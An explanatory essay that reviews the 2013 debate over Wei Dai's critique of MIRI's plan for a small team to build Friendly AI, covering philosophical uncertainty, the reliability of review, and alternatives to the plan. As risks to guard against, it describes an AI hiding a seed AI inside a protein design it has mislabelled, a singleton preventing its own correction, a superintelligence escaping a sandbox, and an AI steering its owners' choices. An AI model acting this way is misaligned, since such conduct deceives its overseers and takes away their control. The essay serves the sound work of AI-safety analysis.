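# Wei Dai's "Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame" and the debate over a small team building Friendly AI

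## What was MIRI planning to do in 2013?

In August 2013, Wei Dai asked how a small team of researchers could ever trust its own answers to philosophical problems enough to launch a superintelligent AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hoped to assemble such a team. Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money and for work on decision theory, raised the question in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a short post on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. The post started an argument about how much anyone can know in philosophy and whether a safer route to advanced AI existed. Dai was still returning to the argument in late 2025.

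MIRI was founded in 2000, according to a short profile it published, and was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped found it and written much of the early work on what he called Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director and wrote much of what it published about strategy. The two men wanted slightly different things from MIRI, which makes it harder to say what "the plan" was.

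A superintelligent AI is called Friendly (FAI) if its designers have given it goals that are good for humanity, and unfriendly (UFAI) if its goals are not. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, a critic of the institute, summarized its reasoning in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). In his summary, there is some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone will build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score it can. Humans will not be able to stop it. So it matters a great deal whether the rule roughly matches what people want, and it won't unless its makers take great care.

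Yudkowsky considered this urgent because of the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems improve themselves or their successors. He had defended a fast version of the idea in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI (2013) published as a book. The first system to go through such a rise might become a singleton, a single decision-maker with enough power to prevent rivals and settle global problems. A Friendly singleton could stop anyone from building an unfriendly AI later, but if the singleton itself were unfriendly, it could just as easily stop anyone from fixing the mistake.

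In the study of forecasting, taking the inside view of a project means reasoning about its own details, while taking the outside view means looking at how similar past projects turned out. The past projects chosen for comparison are called the reference class. For example, an investor taking the outside view of a new company starts from the success rate of earlier companies with comparable founders, and only then listens to the pitch. Yudkowsky argues for a small team almost entirely from the inside view.

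### Why somebody careful had to go first

Dai's post grew out of a comment on Peter Hurford's (2013) *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, which asked for the basis of Yudkowsky's claim that MIRI had a fair chance. Yudkowsky set out much of his case in the same thread. He first argued that nobody else appeared to be doing similar work, or to care enough to do it. He also thought that many of the steps had to be done one after another, so a crowd of researchers arriving late could not make up for lost time. He wrote that pulling on a rope achieves little when many people are already pulling it, but that this was "not a well-tugged rope".

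Large AI laboratories might stop neglecting the problem once it became pressing, but Yudkowsky doubted that they would handle it well. He did not think FAI was an intrinsically enormous job, and he granted that mainstream researchers were good at building huge, straightforward things. But he expected them to fall into one of many fatal traps because they cared one or two orders of magnitude too little.

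Much depends on how long it would take to get from the first human-level AI to a superintelligent one. If it took decades, other people would have time to notice trouble and use whatever safety work existed. The world would get whatever goals the first team had managed to build in if it took only days or weeks. Dai later explained that he had aimed the "Endgame" post mostly at Yudkowsky and had therefore assumed a relatively easy intelligence explosion.

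One commenter in Hurford's thread concluded that MIRI would have a single attempt, in a race against researchers working on an easier problem, and that being 80% of the way there would be no use if everyone died first. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to estimate the odds of things that look impossible beforehand. His rule was to ask whether there was a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem, or any course of action that did not rely on someone else performing a miracle, and he could not find one. That seems a decent reason to work on the problem, but a much weaker reason to expect to solve it. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, pressed him on this. Shulman thought the institute's existence had made a catastrophe less likely, but he still called "medium probability" a big overestimate.

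### Why safety could not wait

If people could add safety to a finished AI, MIRI could have written papers and left others to build the AI. Yudkowsky discussed this in October 2013 with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (a graduate student in computer science) and Dario Amodei (then a biophysicist). He said he had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project thirty years later, just as it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript.

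His worry started with self-modification. When an AI with fixed algorithms learns a new fact incorrectly, the damage can be limited to that mistake. But when an AI rewrites its own code, one error in the part that governs the rewriting can change the goals of every later version, and the system then has no reason to change them back.

Testing helps less than one would hope, because the real conditions differ from the test conditions. Yudkowsky trusted statistics when the trials were alike. After a thousand good draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw from it. But running a policy once in the real world, after it has worked 10,000 times in simulation, is not another draw from the same barrel. Becoming superintelligent would also change many things about the system that nobody had been able to vary in earlier tests.

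From this he concluded that the order of construction matters. A designer who starts with a Friendly architecture can use almost any method in many parts of it. Yudkowsky's example was a component that supplies proofs. If only the validity of the proof matters, the component can find it in any way, provided that the component is not itself a hostile superintelligence capable of breaking out of its sandbox. If the designer instead starts with whatever works and tries to add a Friendly architecture later, some of the pieces might be salvageable, but probably not the whole. Muehlhauser offered autopilot software as an imperfect comparison. Its makers need guarantees about how it will behave, so they choose a different architecture than they would if they only wanted to solve the problem with little effort.

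If Yudkowsky was right about this, the people who understood safety had to help build the AI from the start.

### How far MIRI meant to build it itself

The small-team plan was for MIRI, or a similar small and careful group, to design and launch the first Friendly AI itself. The most direct evidence of this plan is Yudkowsky's answer to Hurford. He wrote that success "most obviously" meant constructing a Friendly AI, and that it would be very dangerous to run MIRI on any model in which it was not trying to build one. He argued that someone who sees their role as lecturing others on ethics, with no intention of solving the problem personally, is very unlikely to face its hardest parts.

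In the same comment, Yudkowsky said he would not count his life wasted if MIRI shut down and somebody else picked up its work. In the October conversation he added that the project did not have to be in "MIRI's basement", but its members had to have worked from the ground up with a level of concern far beyond anything he saw in AI projects at the time. So he firmly believed a careful team should build Friendly AI but was fairly relaxed about which team did it, which is part of why people later disputed whether building it had really been MIRI's plan.

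In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser (2012) called hosting such a team a key part of MIRI's strategy and listed what its members would need. They should have mathematical ability at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, because the work would require a lot of new mathematics. They should be unusually rational, and also altruistic, since the fate of humanity might depend on them. They should be trustworthy, because most of the work would concern AI architecture in general and could do harm if people less worried about safety used it. They should also be so committed that neither a hedge fund nor Google could hire them away with dangerous knowledge.

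Muehlhauser admitted that the number of people on Earth who met every condition might be close to zero, so the institute would have to develop them itself. It would find people with the mathematical talent, which he thought was the hardest thing to teach, train them in rationality and the risks of AI, watch for the few who became deeply committed, and try out the best of those for three months. He grouped the institute with nonprofits that operated on less than a million dollars a year, so it would have little money for this plan.

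One commenter raised an objection that bears on Dai's later question. MIRI seemed to want one philosopher of Yudkowsky's type surrounded by mathematicians, and the commenter asked who would then catch the philosopher's mistakes. The commenter thought that failing to recruit a second such person would be reason enough not to build an FAI team. The emphasis on secrecy also affected how people pictured the team. The opening post of the 2012 LessWrong thread *What does the world look like, the day before FAI efforts succeed?* includes the suggestion of a government-sanctioned cabal doing its research in secret offshore facilities.

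MIRI's actual work in 2013 was more modest. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) reported that MIRI had been doing research, running rationality training and holding an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, but would now do only research. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training. The research was largely mathematical, and MIRI did much of it in workshops. One topic was "tiling" agents, which concerns how an AI that rewrites itself could be sure that its successors would keep the same goals. Others were decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to work out. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, a newsletter of that year, Muehlhauser was pleased at how quickly mathematics got academics' attention. Timothy Gowers,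 a Fields Medallist, had commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours of MIRI posting it.

This programme fits the small-team plan reasonably well, since a team that expected to build a self-modifying AI and feared losing control of its goals would study the tiling problem first. It also fits other plans about equally well, and Muehlhauser had other plans in mind.

### Muehlhauser's doubts

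In the 2012 post that laid out the recruiting plan, Muehlhauser wrote that he did not think an in-house team was obviously the right path. He thought a stronger institute and a supply of very able, very committed people would be worth having either way.

Muehlhauser went further in September 2013, in an exchange with Dai under Dai's 2012 post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* He said he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should eventually try to build an FAI itself. He had always assumed that the job was "super-hard" and would need enormous resources, including for information security and for checking philosophical reasoning far more thoroughly than philosophy departments do. He thought a nonprofit had only a slim chance of building an FAI before the rest of the world built AGI, and that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. He also wondered whether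 Dai had written for Yudkowsky and was now getting answers from somebody with a different view.

Muehlhauser valued FAI research partly for what it would teach. He expected that only people who tried it would find out how hard it was, which parts they could hand to outsiders, and which parts they should keep secret. It also helped that mathematics drew in very able researchers who would not have come for strategy papers, and some of them went on to think about strategy. Finally, he argued that more safety work is better than less. Even if FAI proved extremely hard, he suggested to Dai, an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it would be preferable to one with 40.

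In Hurford's thread he had said that building a movement and learning more were probably the best things anyone could do about AI risk at the time, and that his views had shifted even since the strategy post in April. Someone asked whether he had noticed the warning sign that he was finding new reasons for what he had already decided to do. He said yes, but that these were much the same reasons that had originally persuaded him to turn to mathematics. His account to Karnofsky in October is consistent with that answer.

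If Dai's argument showed that no small team can know its design is right, it would seriously undermine Yudkowsky's main aim, but most of Muehlhauser's reasons for running mathematics workshops would still hold.

### Shulman's defence

Dai had been asking how an FAI team could avoid creating an unfriendly AI by accident. His "Endgame" post opens with Shulman's reply and responds to it. Shulman expected that the team's members, if everything else about the team was as good as it could be, would "adopt very high standards of proof" and recognise their biases and the limits of their abilities. He said one of the main purposes of keeping the team small was to let it abandon any line of research or design that its members could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire".

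Under this defence, the team's small size is a safety feature. A whole research field cannot easily abandon an idea, since anyone who disagrees can carry on alone and there is usually some reward for doing so. A dozen or so people, picked for caution and with no product to ship, might be able to. They also need not be right about everything, as long as they can tell when they have failed to show that they are right.

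Shulman's argument depends heavily on "supposing" that people would behave like this, and real people might not. In the 2012 post, Dai had already listed ways a team might fail to stop. Its members might overrate their own abilities, be unwilling to throw away years of theory, or grow attached to their standing as the people working on FAI. Or the majority might vote to give up, and a few dissenters might leave and use what they had learned to start their own AGI project.

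The plan also required the team to eventually find and launch a design that met its own standard of proof, because on Yudkowsky's premises, a team that stopped would leave the field to somebody less careful.

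## Could a small team know that its design was right?

Shulman's defence was that a careful team would stop if it could not show its design to be safe. Dai thought that such a team would have to stop every time. His argument takes up one paragraph of *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* and has four steps:

1. Philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction, but they have fully solved almost no significant problem, in the sense of agreeing that some idea can be the last word on it.
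2. Anyone who designs an FAI makes many philosophical assumptions, some of them without noticing, and the AI may fix many of these forever as the principles of a new world.
3. Judging by philosophy's record, a team is very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the problems involved, so it can't reach Shulman's "very high standards of proof".
4. If people can already foresee this, there is no point in aiming for it.

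The problems raised in the thread included metaethics (what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true), decision theory, and anthropics (how to reason from the fact that one exists to observe anything). A singleton with a wrong answer to one of these could apply it everywhere.

Dai moves rather quickly from a claim about agreement to a claim about correctness. A team could be right about a question on which all other philosophers disagree, but it would still need a way to tell that it was right, and I think the argument is persuasive mostly for that reason. The word "forever" is also open to challenge. One commenter asked whether a design could avoid fixing its principles permanently, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked with MIRI, doubted that anyone had to solve the hard problems first.

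### When past cases should count

Dai had mostly ignored LessWrong's debates about inside and outside views, because they tended to be about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. He thought no outside view could rule one out, and that even a small chance of one justified far more preparation. When he considered MIRI's endgame, he applied rules about inside and outside views that came from the people he was arguing with.

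In *The Weak Inside View*, a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) gives one rule for choosing between the inside and outside views. He trusts a "strong" inside view when every piece of a problem is precisely predictable, which is how engineers can plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch. He prefers the outside view when a problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems" and people working on such problems are usually too optimistic and run into unforeseen trouble. Dai quoted only the part about the outside view, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue that it was wrong or did not apply.

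The evidence for the outside view comes from fairly everyday tasks. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes experiments in which people were much too optimistic about when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Their predictions got worse if they pictured where and how they would do it, and improved if they just recalled when they had finished the year before.

In his post, Yudkowsky also thinks the outside view fails for "new things under the Sun". Somebody building the first Friendly AI could obviously claim this exception. He had long wanted to limit the use of outside views. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) told Hanson that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, a character objects that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had generalised only over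 things almost as alike as flips of one coin.

But this way out doesn't justify a launch. For unprecedented things, Yudkowsky allows only a "weak" inside view, which gives loose, qualitative conclusions where the evidence is lopsided. That might be enough to predict that faster minds would speed up technology, but it is far from enough to confirm that ten or twenty philosophical answers are right. To meet Shulman's standard, the team would need to make its design as predictable as the moon rocket, and nobody in the thread explained how to do that for metaethics.

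Dai's other rule comes from *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013), which recommends using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view if one knows something special about the case. For example, Muehlhauser would choose a restaurant in San Francisco by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and his general liking for Asian food, then adjust if he had just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet. He wanted people to say "an outside view" rather than "the outside view" to discourage what he called "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own comparison.

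Dai found this rule harder to apply, so he closed by asking readers what reference classes people should use besides past attempts to solve philosophical problems. He also asked what a future team could know about its own case that would justify overriding the pessimistic conclusion.

Neither question has a neutral answer, because choosing a reference class requires some theory of what matters. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) gives the example of predicting how long a dictator will last. The forecaster can narrow the class to dictators of small countries, and then to dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Qaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, a class with one member.

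### Is the history of philosophy a fair comparison?

A commenter objected that Dai's first step rested on a selection effect. On this view, philosophy looks hopeless only because people usually stop calling a problem philosophy once they solve it. They either turn it into a science or dismiss the question as a superstition. Galileo and Newton thought of their work as philosophy, and Descartes published his geometry as an appendix to a philosophical book.

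Somebody answered with a passage from the philosopher David Chalmers, who later published a full version of the argument in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). The paper used the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which put thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments. About 47% replied. Only one view, that the external world exists and we can know about it, got more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the most popular view had less than 60%.

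Some of the widest splits were on questions an FAI team might have to face. In normative ethics, 26% favoured deontology (duties and rules), 24% consequentialism (outcomes) and 18% virtue ethics (character). On personal identity, which matters if an AI is going to copy or alter minds, 34% held a psychological view and 17% a biological one. In Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in decision theory, a person chooses whether to take one box or two from somebody who has already predicted the choice. Two boxes got 31%, one box got 21% and other answers got 47%.

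People naturally disagree about the questions they are currently debating, so Chalmers wanted to compare fields by the questions each had considered big in the past. He had no survey from 1809 or 1909, so he used two lists of problems. David Hilbert set out 23 problems for mathematics in 1900, and by Chalmers's count mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* came out in 1912, and philosophers had reached universal agreement on none of its problems. Chalmers granted that psychology, logic, linguistics and economics had split off from philosophy since 1809, but thought they had taken too few of the big questions with them to close the gap.

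Later evidence hasn't changed the picture much. PhilPapers planned a larger survey for 2020, with 40 main questions, and its draft list included one on whether philosophy makes no progress, a little or a lot. Even a repeat survey after eleven years gives little evidence about the long periods that interested Chalmers. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still finds no convergence on the big questions, though it cites several more optimistic philosophers.

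Dai himself replied to the selection effect by saying that the problems that had left philosophy were generally ones where people could check a proposed answer directly, with a proof or an experiment. The problems in FAI design did not seem to be like that, so he saw no obvious reason to count those successes. The commenter answered that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. Cognitive science, for example, would have been much harder if the brain had been only a conduit for the soul. This is a fair point, but it helps a future team only if its problems turn out to be checkable, since otherwise the team would have only arguments to rely on.

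Chalmers explains that argument alone is weak in philosophy because an opponent can nearly always reject one of the premises without giving up much. A good argument therefore tends to make the disagreement more sophisticated rather than resolve it. He still thinks that a person can sometimes know a conclusion that equally able colleagues reject, and that a small school might have found the truth without convincing anyone else. This offers a small team only limited comfort, because a school that is wrong can be just as united.

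### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky asked Dai whether he accepted that "hard" philosophical problems are not hard in the way that predicting a protein's structure is. Yudkowsky expected the real answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions.

Dai did not see what an answer's length had to do with how hard it was to find. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Its answer is a single bit, yes or no, yet the problem is very hard. If Yudkowsky meant to include the justification, Dai doubted that it would fit on a page. He didn't think anyone knew how to justify a philosophical answer the way a proof justifies a theorem. People could only gain confidence very slowly, by trying and failing to find flaws in an idea or to find a better one. A team in a race may not have time for such a slow process.

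Yudkowsky had implied in a private message that he had the true answers about free will, the nature of truth, and whether a tree makes a sound if it falls with nobody listening. Dai accepted Yudkowsky's answer about the tree because it seemed to be the standard one in philosophy. Dai had strong reservations about the other two answers, and asked whether Yudkowsky thought the outside view did not apply to him.

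Yudkowsky more or less did think that. He was willing to discount the failure of people who took completely different approaches. The philosophers who could not agree about free will seemed to him "like entirely different sorts of creatures", and he did not see them as part of his reference class. But Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, had solved free will in the same way he had. If Drescher had also spent decades trying to find a good "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI could use to be sure that a computation is not a person, with methods like Yudkowsky's, Yudkowsky would be nervous, even with only one case to go on.

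A rule that excludes everyone who thinks differently leaves very little evidence that could count against you. Dai challenged this by asking whether the class should include the people who had found the same answer about the tree, or Dai himself, who had independently reached some of the same ideas in decision theory.

Dai's best candidates were the inventors of three ideas that Yudkowsky's circle admired. Utilitarianism judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce. Bayesian decision theory tells an agent to update its probabilities on evidence and choose the act with the best expected result. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. Dai said the inventors of each had missed problems that others found later. Another commenter had cited the last two ideas as examples of philosophical success. Dai agreed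 that they had looked very good, and asked how an FAI team with ideas of that quality could ever be confident that those ideas were final.

I find this comparison much harder to dismiss than the one with academic philosophers. These were precise, mathematical ideas from very able people, and they still had gaps. For example, standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and MIRI's work on logical uncertainty was an attempt to fill that gap.

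Drescher's views did not give Yudkowsky much support either. Dai reported that when he and Drescher last discussed one promising approach to free will, which treated decisions as logical facts, Drescher was not highly confident in it and was still looking for alternatives.

Dai's fear about the philosophical problems was that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that Yudkowsky would fail and waste his donors' money. He recalled that Yudkowsky used to say he had "solved metaethics". Dai had read the solution, found it totally unsatisfying and written several posts explaining why. He had also written about holes in Yudkowsky's arguments on utilitarianism and personal identity.

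A near miss might even be worse than no attempt. When Muehlhauser suggested that an AI built with more safety effort must be preferable to one built with less, Dai replied that actively bad goals lie close to good ones in the space of possible designs. An AI indifferent to people might turn everything into paperclips, but one built around human concerns, with something important reversed, might maximise suffering.

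### How good would the checking have to be?

Some invented numbers help here. They are illustrations, and neither Dai nor Shulman proposed them.

Suppose a design depends on ten philosophical assumptions, each 90% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. To be 90% sure of the whole design, the team would need to be about 99% sure of each assumption.

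In practice the assumptions would not be independent. The same few people would have produced all of them with the same habits of thought, so they would tend to be right or wrong together, which makes 35% too pessimistic. If the ten were always right or wrong together, the chance that all were right would be 90%. Some mistakes might also be harmless, or the AI might be able to correct them.

Shulman was relying on the team to reject bad designs, though. If 20 of 100 candidate designs are sound, and the team's review passes 95% of the sound designs and 25% of the unsound ones, it will approve 19 sound designs and 20 unsound ones. An approved design would then have about a 49% chance of being sound, even though the review rejects three quarters of the unsound designs. If the review passed only 1% of the unsound designs, that chance would be about 96%.

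Shulman's defence therefore needs more than a team that is willing to stop, because the team would stop only for mistakes it noticed, and Dai feared the ones it would miss. If Yudkowsky is right about his own abilities, the share of designs that are sound before review should be higher than 20%. If it were 60%, a design that passed even the weaker review would have about an 85% chance of being sound. That is much better, but it is not a very high standard of proof when everyone's future is at stake.

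Extra reviewers could help a lot if they made different mistakes. Three independent reviews, each as likely as the first to pass an unsound design, would together pass fewer than 2% of unsound designs, and a design that passed all three would have about a 93% chance of being sound. If all three reviewers made the same mistakes, that chance would stay at 49%.

A commenter under Dai's 2012 post, *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, described how publishers handle a similar problem by giving the same text to two proofreaders and using the overlap in the errors they find to estimate how many are left. If one finds 20 errors and the other 15, with 10 in common, the usual estimate is 30 in total, which leaves 5 that neither found. Another commenter pointed out that separate teams' mistakes are not really independent, and cited a 1997 paper by Hatton on whether several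 average versions of a program are better than one good one. Errors are also easier to confirm in proofreading than in philosophy, because everybody can recognise a misspelling once somebody points to it.

### Would the team be sane enough?

Dai wrote the 2012 post in response to the argument that it was too early to reject Yudkowsky's approach, and that people should investigate whether it was feasible and safe before deciding. He agreed, but thought the investigation was itself dangerous if overconfidence, sunk costs or attachment to status kept the investigators from giving up.

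It is not obvious how to select against this. One commenter noted that the people who understand FAI best may also be the most likely to become attached to being FAI researchers. Others pointed out that a person's worst lapses might matter more than their average behavior. A researcher who is perfectly rational 99% of the time but has occasional fits of rage could be more dangerous than a stable but slightly less rational colleague.

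Most of the proposed remedies were therefore organisational. A separate group, whose future jobs didn't depend on the answer, could judge feasibility. One team could try to prove that a design would work while another tried to disprove it, and then the two could swap roles. Someone mentioned a group writing software for NASA in which the testers and programmers had a semi-hostile relationship.

The most attractive model was the public contest that cryptographers use to choose a standard. Dozens of teams submit designs and attack each other's, and other researchers join in. This deals with much of the independence problem, because the attackers come from different places and gain by finding a flaw. The commenter who suggested it thought that an FAI organisation would probably lack the people and money to run one. Flaws would also be harder to confirm, since others can usually check a successful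 attack on a cipher, whereas a philosopher who finds a flaw in a theory of value may only start another argument. And an open contest would publish the knowledge that the small-team plan was meant to keep from careless people.

Muehlhauser called several of these ideas reasonable. He said MIRI was still years away from recruiting an FAI team, and he hoped matters would become clearer with time. Dai thought they were already clear enough to affect what MIRI should do. He argued that every remedy proposed so far would at least double the resources required and slow the team down further compared with people who did not care about Friendliness, and that a small nonprofit had neither the resources nor the time to spare.

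Another commenter was more hopeful about funding, and argued that if AGI was several decades away and the cautious were right, their view would become standard and money would follow. Someone replied with a scenario in which governments could afford an unsafe AGI in 2090 but a Friendly one only in 2120. It seems unlikely to me that all of them would wait thirty years when whoever moved first might control the future, unless the danger had become very easy to demonstrate.

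Dai also asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it decided that the work was too dangerous. By then its papers and workshops might have drawn in many people who simply found the technical problems interesting. Even if Shulman's small team abandoned its own design, it couldn't make these people stop working on theirs.

Dai applied the same suspicion to himself. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, Dai (2012) listed the alternatives that critics had proposed, from computer security to uploading human minds, and noted that few critics agreed on any of them. He had favoured uploading and intelligence amplification (raising human intelligence before attempting superintelligent AI), but noticed that he tended to be most optimistic about the technologies he had studied least. He concluded that he could not trust any of the critics, including himself, and that Yudkowsky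 and his colleagues were probably not much better.

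## Was there a better plan than a small team?

Yudkowsky thought, roughly, that the small team would probably fail but was still the right plan because every alternative was worse. Several people proposed plans they thought were better. With most of these plans, as with the small team, someone less careful might build AGI first.

### Could most of the philosophy wait?

Christiano, who disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points, also disagreed with Dai. In the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he doubted that a good outcome required anyone to solve hard philosophical problems first. He thought people could try to build AI that pursues whatever they would have pursued if they had thought for longer. Such an AI might leave its owners in control so they could keep making choices, or help them reach a more robust solution later. It would have worked if people who did think for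 longer would agree that it had basically followed their wishes. That would be mostly an empirical question, though a hard one to test.

He also argued more generally that there are usually many ways to achieve something, and that it would be odd if all of them required the same impossible step. So he asked Dai to name one hard philosophical problem and argue that people must solve it before human-level AI arrives.

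Dai couldn't name one problem common to all designs, because he thought each would have its own. For Christiano's design, the problem was what "thought longer" and "remain in control" meant. An AI will inevitably affect which options people have and which they choose. If an owner approves every decision, but the AI picks the three options to show and writes the descriptions, it isn't obvious who is in control. Dai wasn't reassured that the question was empirical, because whether a program has security holes is also an empirical question, and it is hard to test. Programmers have a poor record of finding all the holes.

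Christiano replied that people don't have to define something formally to achieve it. That is true of most things people achieve, and Dai had not shown that every attempt to keep control must fail. But informal understanding usually works because people notice when something has gone wrong and correct it, and they might not notice if the AI was shaping their judgement.

Dai's larger worry was competition. For this part of the argument he dropped his assumption of an easy intelligence explosion. If AI improved more slowly, he expected value drift, meaning a change in humanity's overall values rather than in any one person's. Some people have values that are easy to pass on to an AI, or think they do, such as those who would fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. Others care mainly about short-term rewards like academic fame. Both groups can use a new kind of AI immediately,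 while more careful people are still working out how to control it. Dai expected safety work to depend on the AI's architecture, so careful people would fall behind again with every big advance. He thought only a singleton could prevent this.

How much they would lose depends on whether the delays add up. If two groups start with equal resources that double every year, and the careful group is always six months behind, its share of the total falls to about 41% and stays there. If it instead loses another six months at each of ten advances and never catches up, its share falls to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but Dai's conclusion depends on something like the second case.

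Christiano granted that a singleton could deal with the problem by blocking the technology. He pointed out that the same is true of any dangerous technology, and that one could have made the same argument about early explosives. He thought this fell far short of showing that only a singleton would work.

Christiano then proposed a test for interventions that bring forward both the arrival of AI and the start of serious safety work. He would tentatively welcome one that brought safety work forward by twice as much as AI, and he would call a factor of ten a clear win. He had once thought that even a factor of 1.1 would be a big win, but a short discussion with Shulman persuaded him to raise the cutoff. He took Dai to be saying that no ratio would be high enough.

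If AI arrives a year sooner, a ratio of 1.1 gives safety researchers about five extra weeks before it comes, a ratio of 2 gives them an extra year, and a ratio of 10 gives them nine extra years. In each case the world loses a year in which something else could have improved its chances. Accepting a ratio of 2 therefore means valuing a year of safety research at least as highly as a year of delay. Dai doubted that the research would succeed and saw other uses for the delay. He did not offer a ratio, but asked Christiano to describe a future in which people like the two of them kept a large share of the universe just by starting safety work sooner.

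They planned to continue in person at a MIRI workshop. Around then, Dai told Muehlhauser that he thought a fast, local intelligence explosion and a slower, more distributed one were about equally likely. He said Christiano seemed similarly unsure but was much more optimistic about how either would turn out, and Dai had not yet worked out why.

Karnofsky wanted to postpone the philosophy for a different reason. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he imagined MIRI launching an AI after 100 of the world's most able people had checked its safety argument, and he still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He quoted Dai's point that cryptographers still find security proofs that are wrong or that rest on a bad definition of security. He proposed "tool" AI instead, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an "agent" carries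 out the action itself. People could use the tool to work on Friendliness.

When he met Yudkowsky in October 2013, Karnofsky argued that researchers should tackle these problems in a laboratory where they could experiment on a real AI. Yudkowsky thought people would follow a tool's advice without really understanding it. They might ask for a way to make a protein that cures malaria and get a design that also contained the seed of a small AI, labeled as something that made the cure more efficient. Amodei expected people to catch this with tools that displayed the AI's internal state and its predictions. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to understand from the inside. Amodei called that the linchpin of the disagreement, and nobody could test it in 2013.

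### Smarter people first

Dai's favourite alternative was intelligence amplification. In 2011 he had argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building an FAI. Humans seemed to him just barely smart enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence. He thought it would be a surprising coincidence if building an FAI took the same level of intelligence, and since FAI is harder, it probably takes more.

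Dai suggested that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI first rises and then falls as the builders get smarter. Presumably the least able can't build anything dangerous and the most able get it right, so the risk is highest for those in between. Dai feared that humanity was in this middle range. He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, while trying to delay all significant AI projects until they grew up. Another option was brain emulation, or running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, followed by enhancing the copy. He thought that if something went wrong, the resulting future would at least be more likely to reflect some human values.

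Yudkowsky (2008) had already argued against waiting for human enhancement, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He mainly targeted an extreme version, in which somebody scans a brain into a computer and upgrades it to superintelligence. Anyone who could do that would have more computing power than an AI needs, and probably better cognitive science too, so somebody would already have built an AI. He compared the idea to inflating a bird to the size of a 747 when it would be easier to build the 747. He objected to milder enhancement because raising an average person's IQ to 140 doesn't give the world a better mind than the ones it already has. He also feared that regulators would forbid the experiments, and noted that even geniuses take years to learn their subject.

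Yudkowsky wrote that working on FAI would have done no harm if AI turned out to be far harder than enhancement, but that "the wait could be fatal" if AI was easier.

Dai replied that this left out the possibility that UFAI is about as hard as intelligence amplification and FAI is much harder than either. In that case, work on FAI would do harm by taking resources from amplification and making it more likely that a UFAI came first. This is a good reply, since "no harm done" assumes that research on FAI does nothing to speed up other AI. But Dai's plan has a timing problem too. A child born through embryo selection in 2014 would be 25 in 2039, and Dai had no way to make everyone else wait.

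In a September 2013 post of quick thoughts that he warned might change, Muehlhauser doubted that FAI needed a team of people with IQs of 200. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years if they studied the right problems and were not racing against UFAI. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either increases much with IQ above about 140. His estimate gives the small-team plan only limited support, because it assumes no race against UFAI and the team would be in one.

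His main worry about amplification was that everyone would use it. It would speed up science and the economy as a whole, and he leaned towards thinking that a world with slower growth had a better chance of getting FAI first. The benefits would go mainly to FAI researchers only if they could keep the technique secret or nobody else wanted it. His example of the second case was a treatment with a 10% risk of cancer, which a few devoted people might accept but most AI researchers would not.

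One commenter thought Muehlhauser should have asked how often a team that believed it had built an FAI would be right, and whether a team with IQs of 200 would be right more often than one with IQs of 150. This fits Dai's fear of wrong answers much better than Muehlhauser's question does. Even if merely brilliant people could find a sound design, smarter people might be much better at rejecting unsound ones. But Muehlhauser's doubt applies here too, because IQ may not measure the ability to notice one's own philosophical mistakes.

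### A field instead of a team

According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October meeting, Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was "too big for you and your team". He thought that people Yudkowsky had trained personally would not be enough, and that the problem needed to become a field like string theory, with a diverse and decentralised community of brilliant academics.

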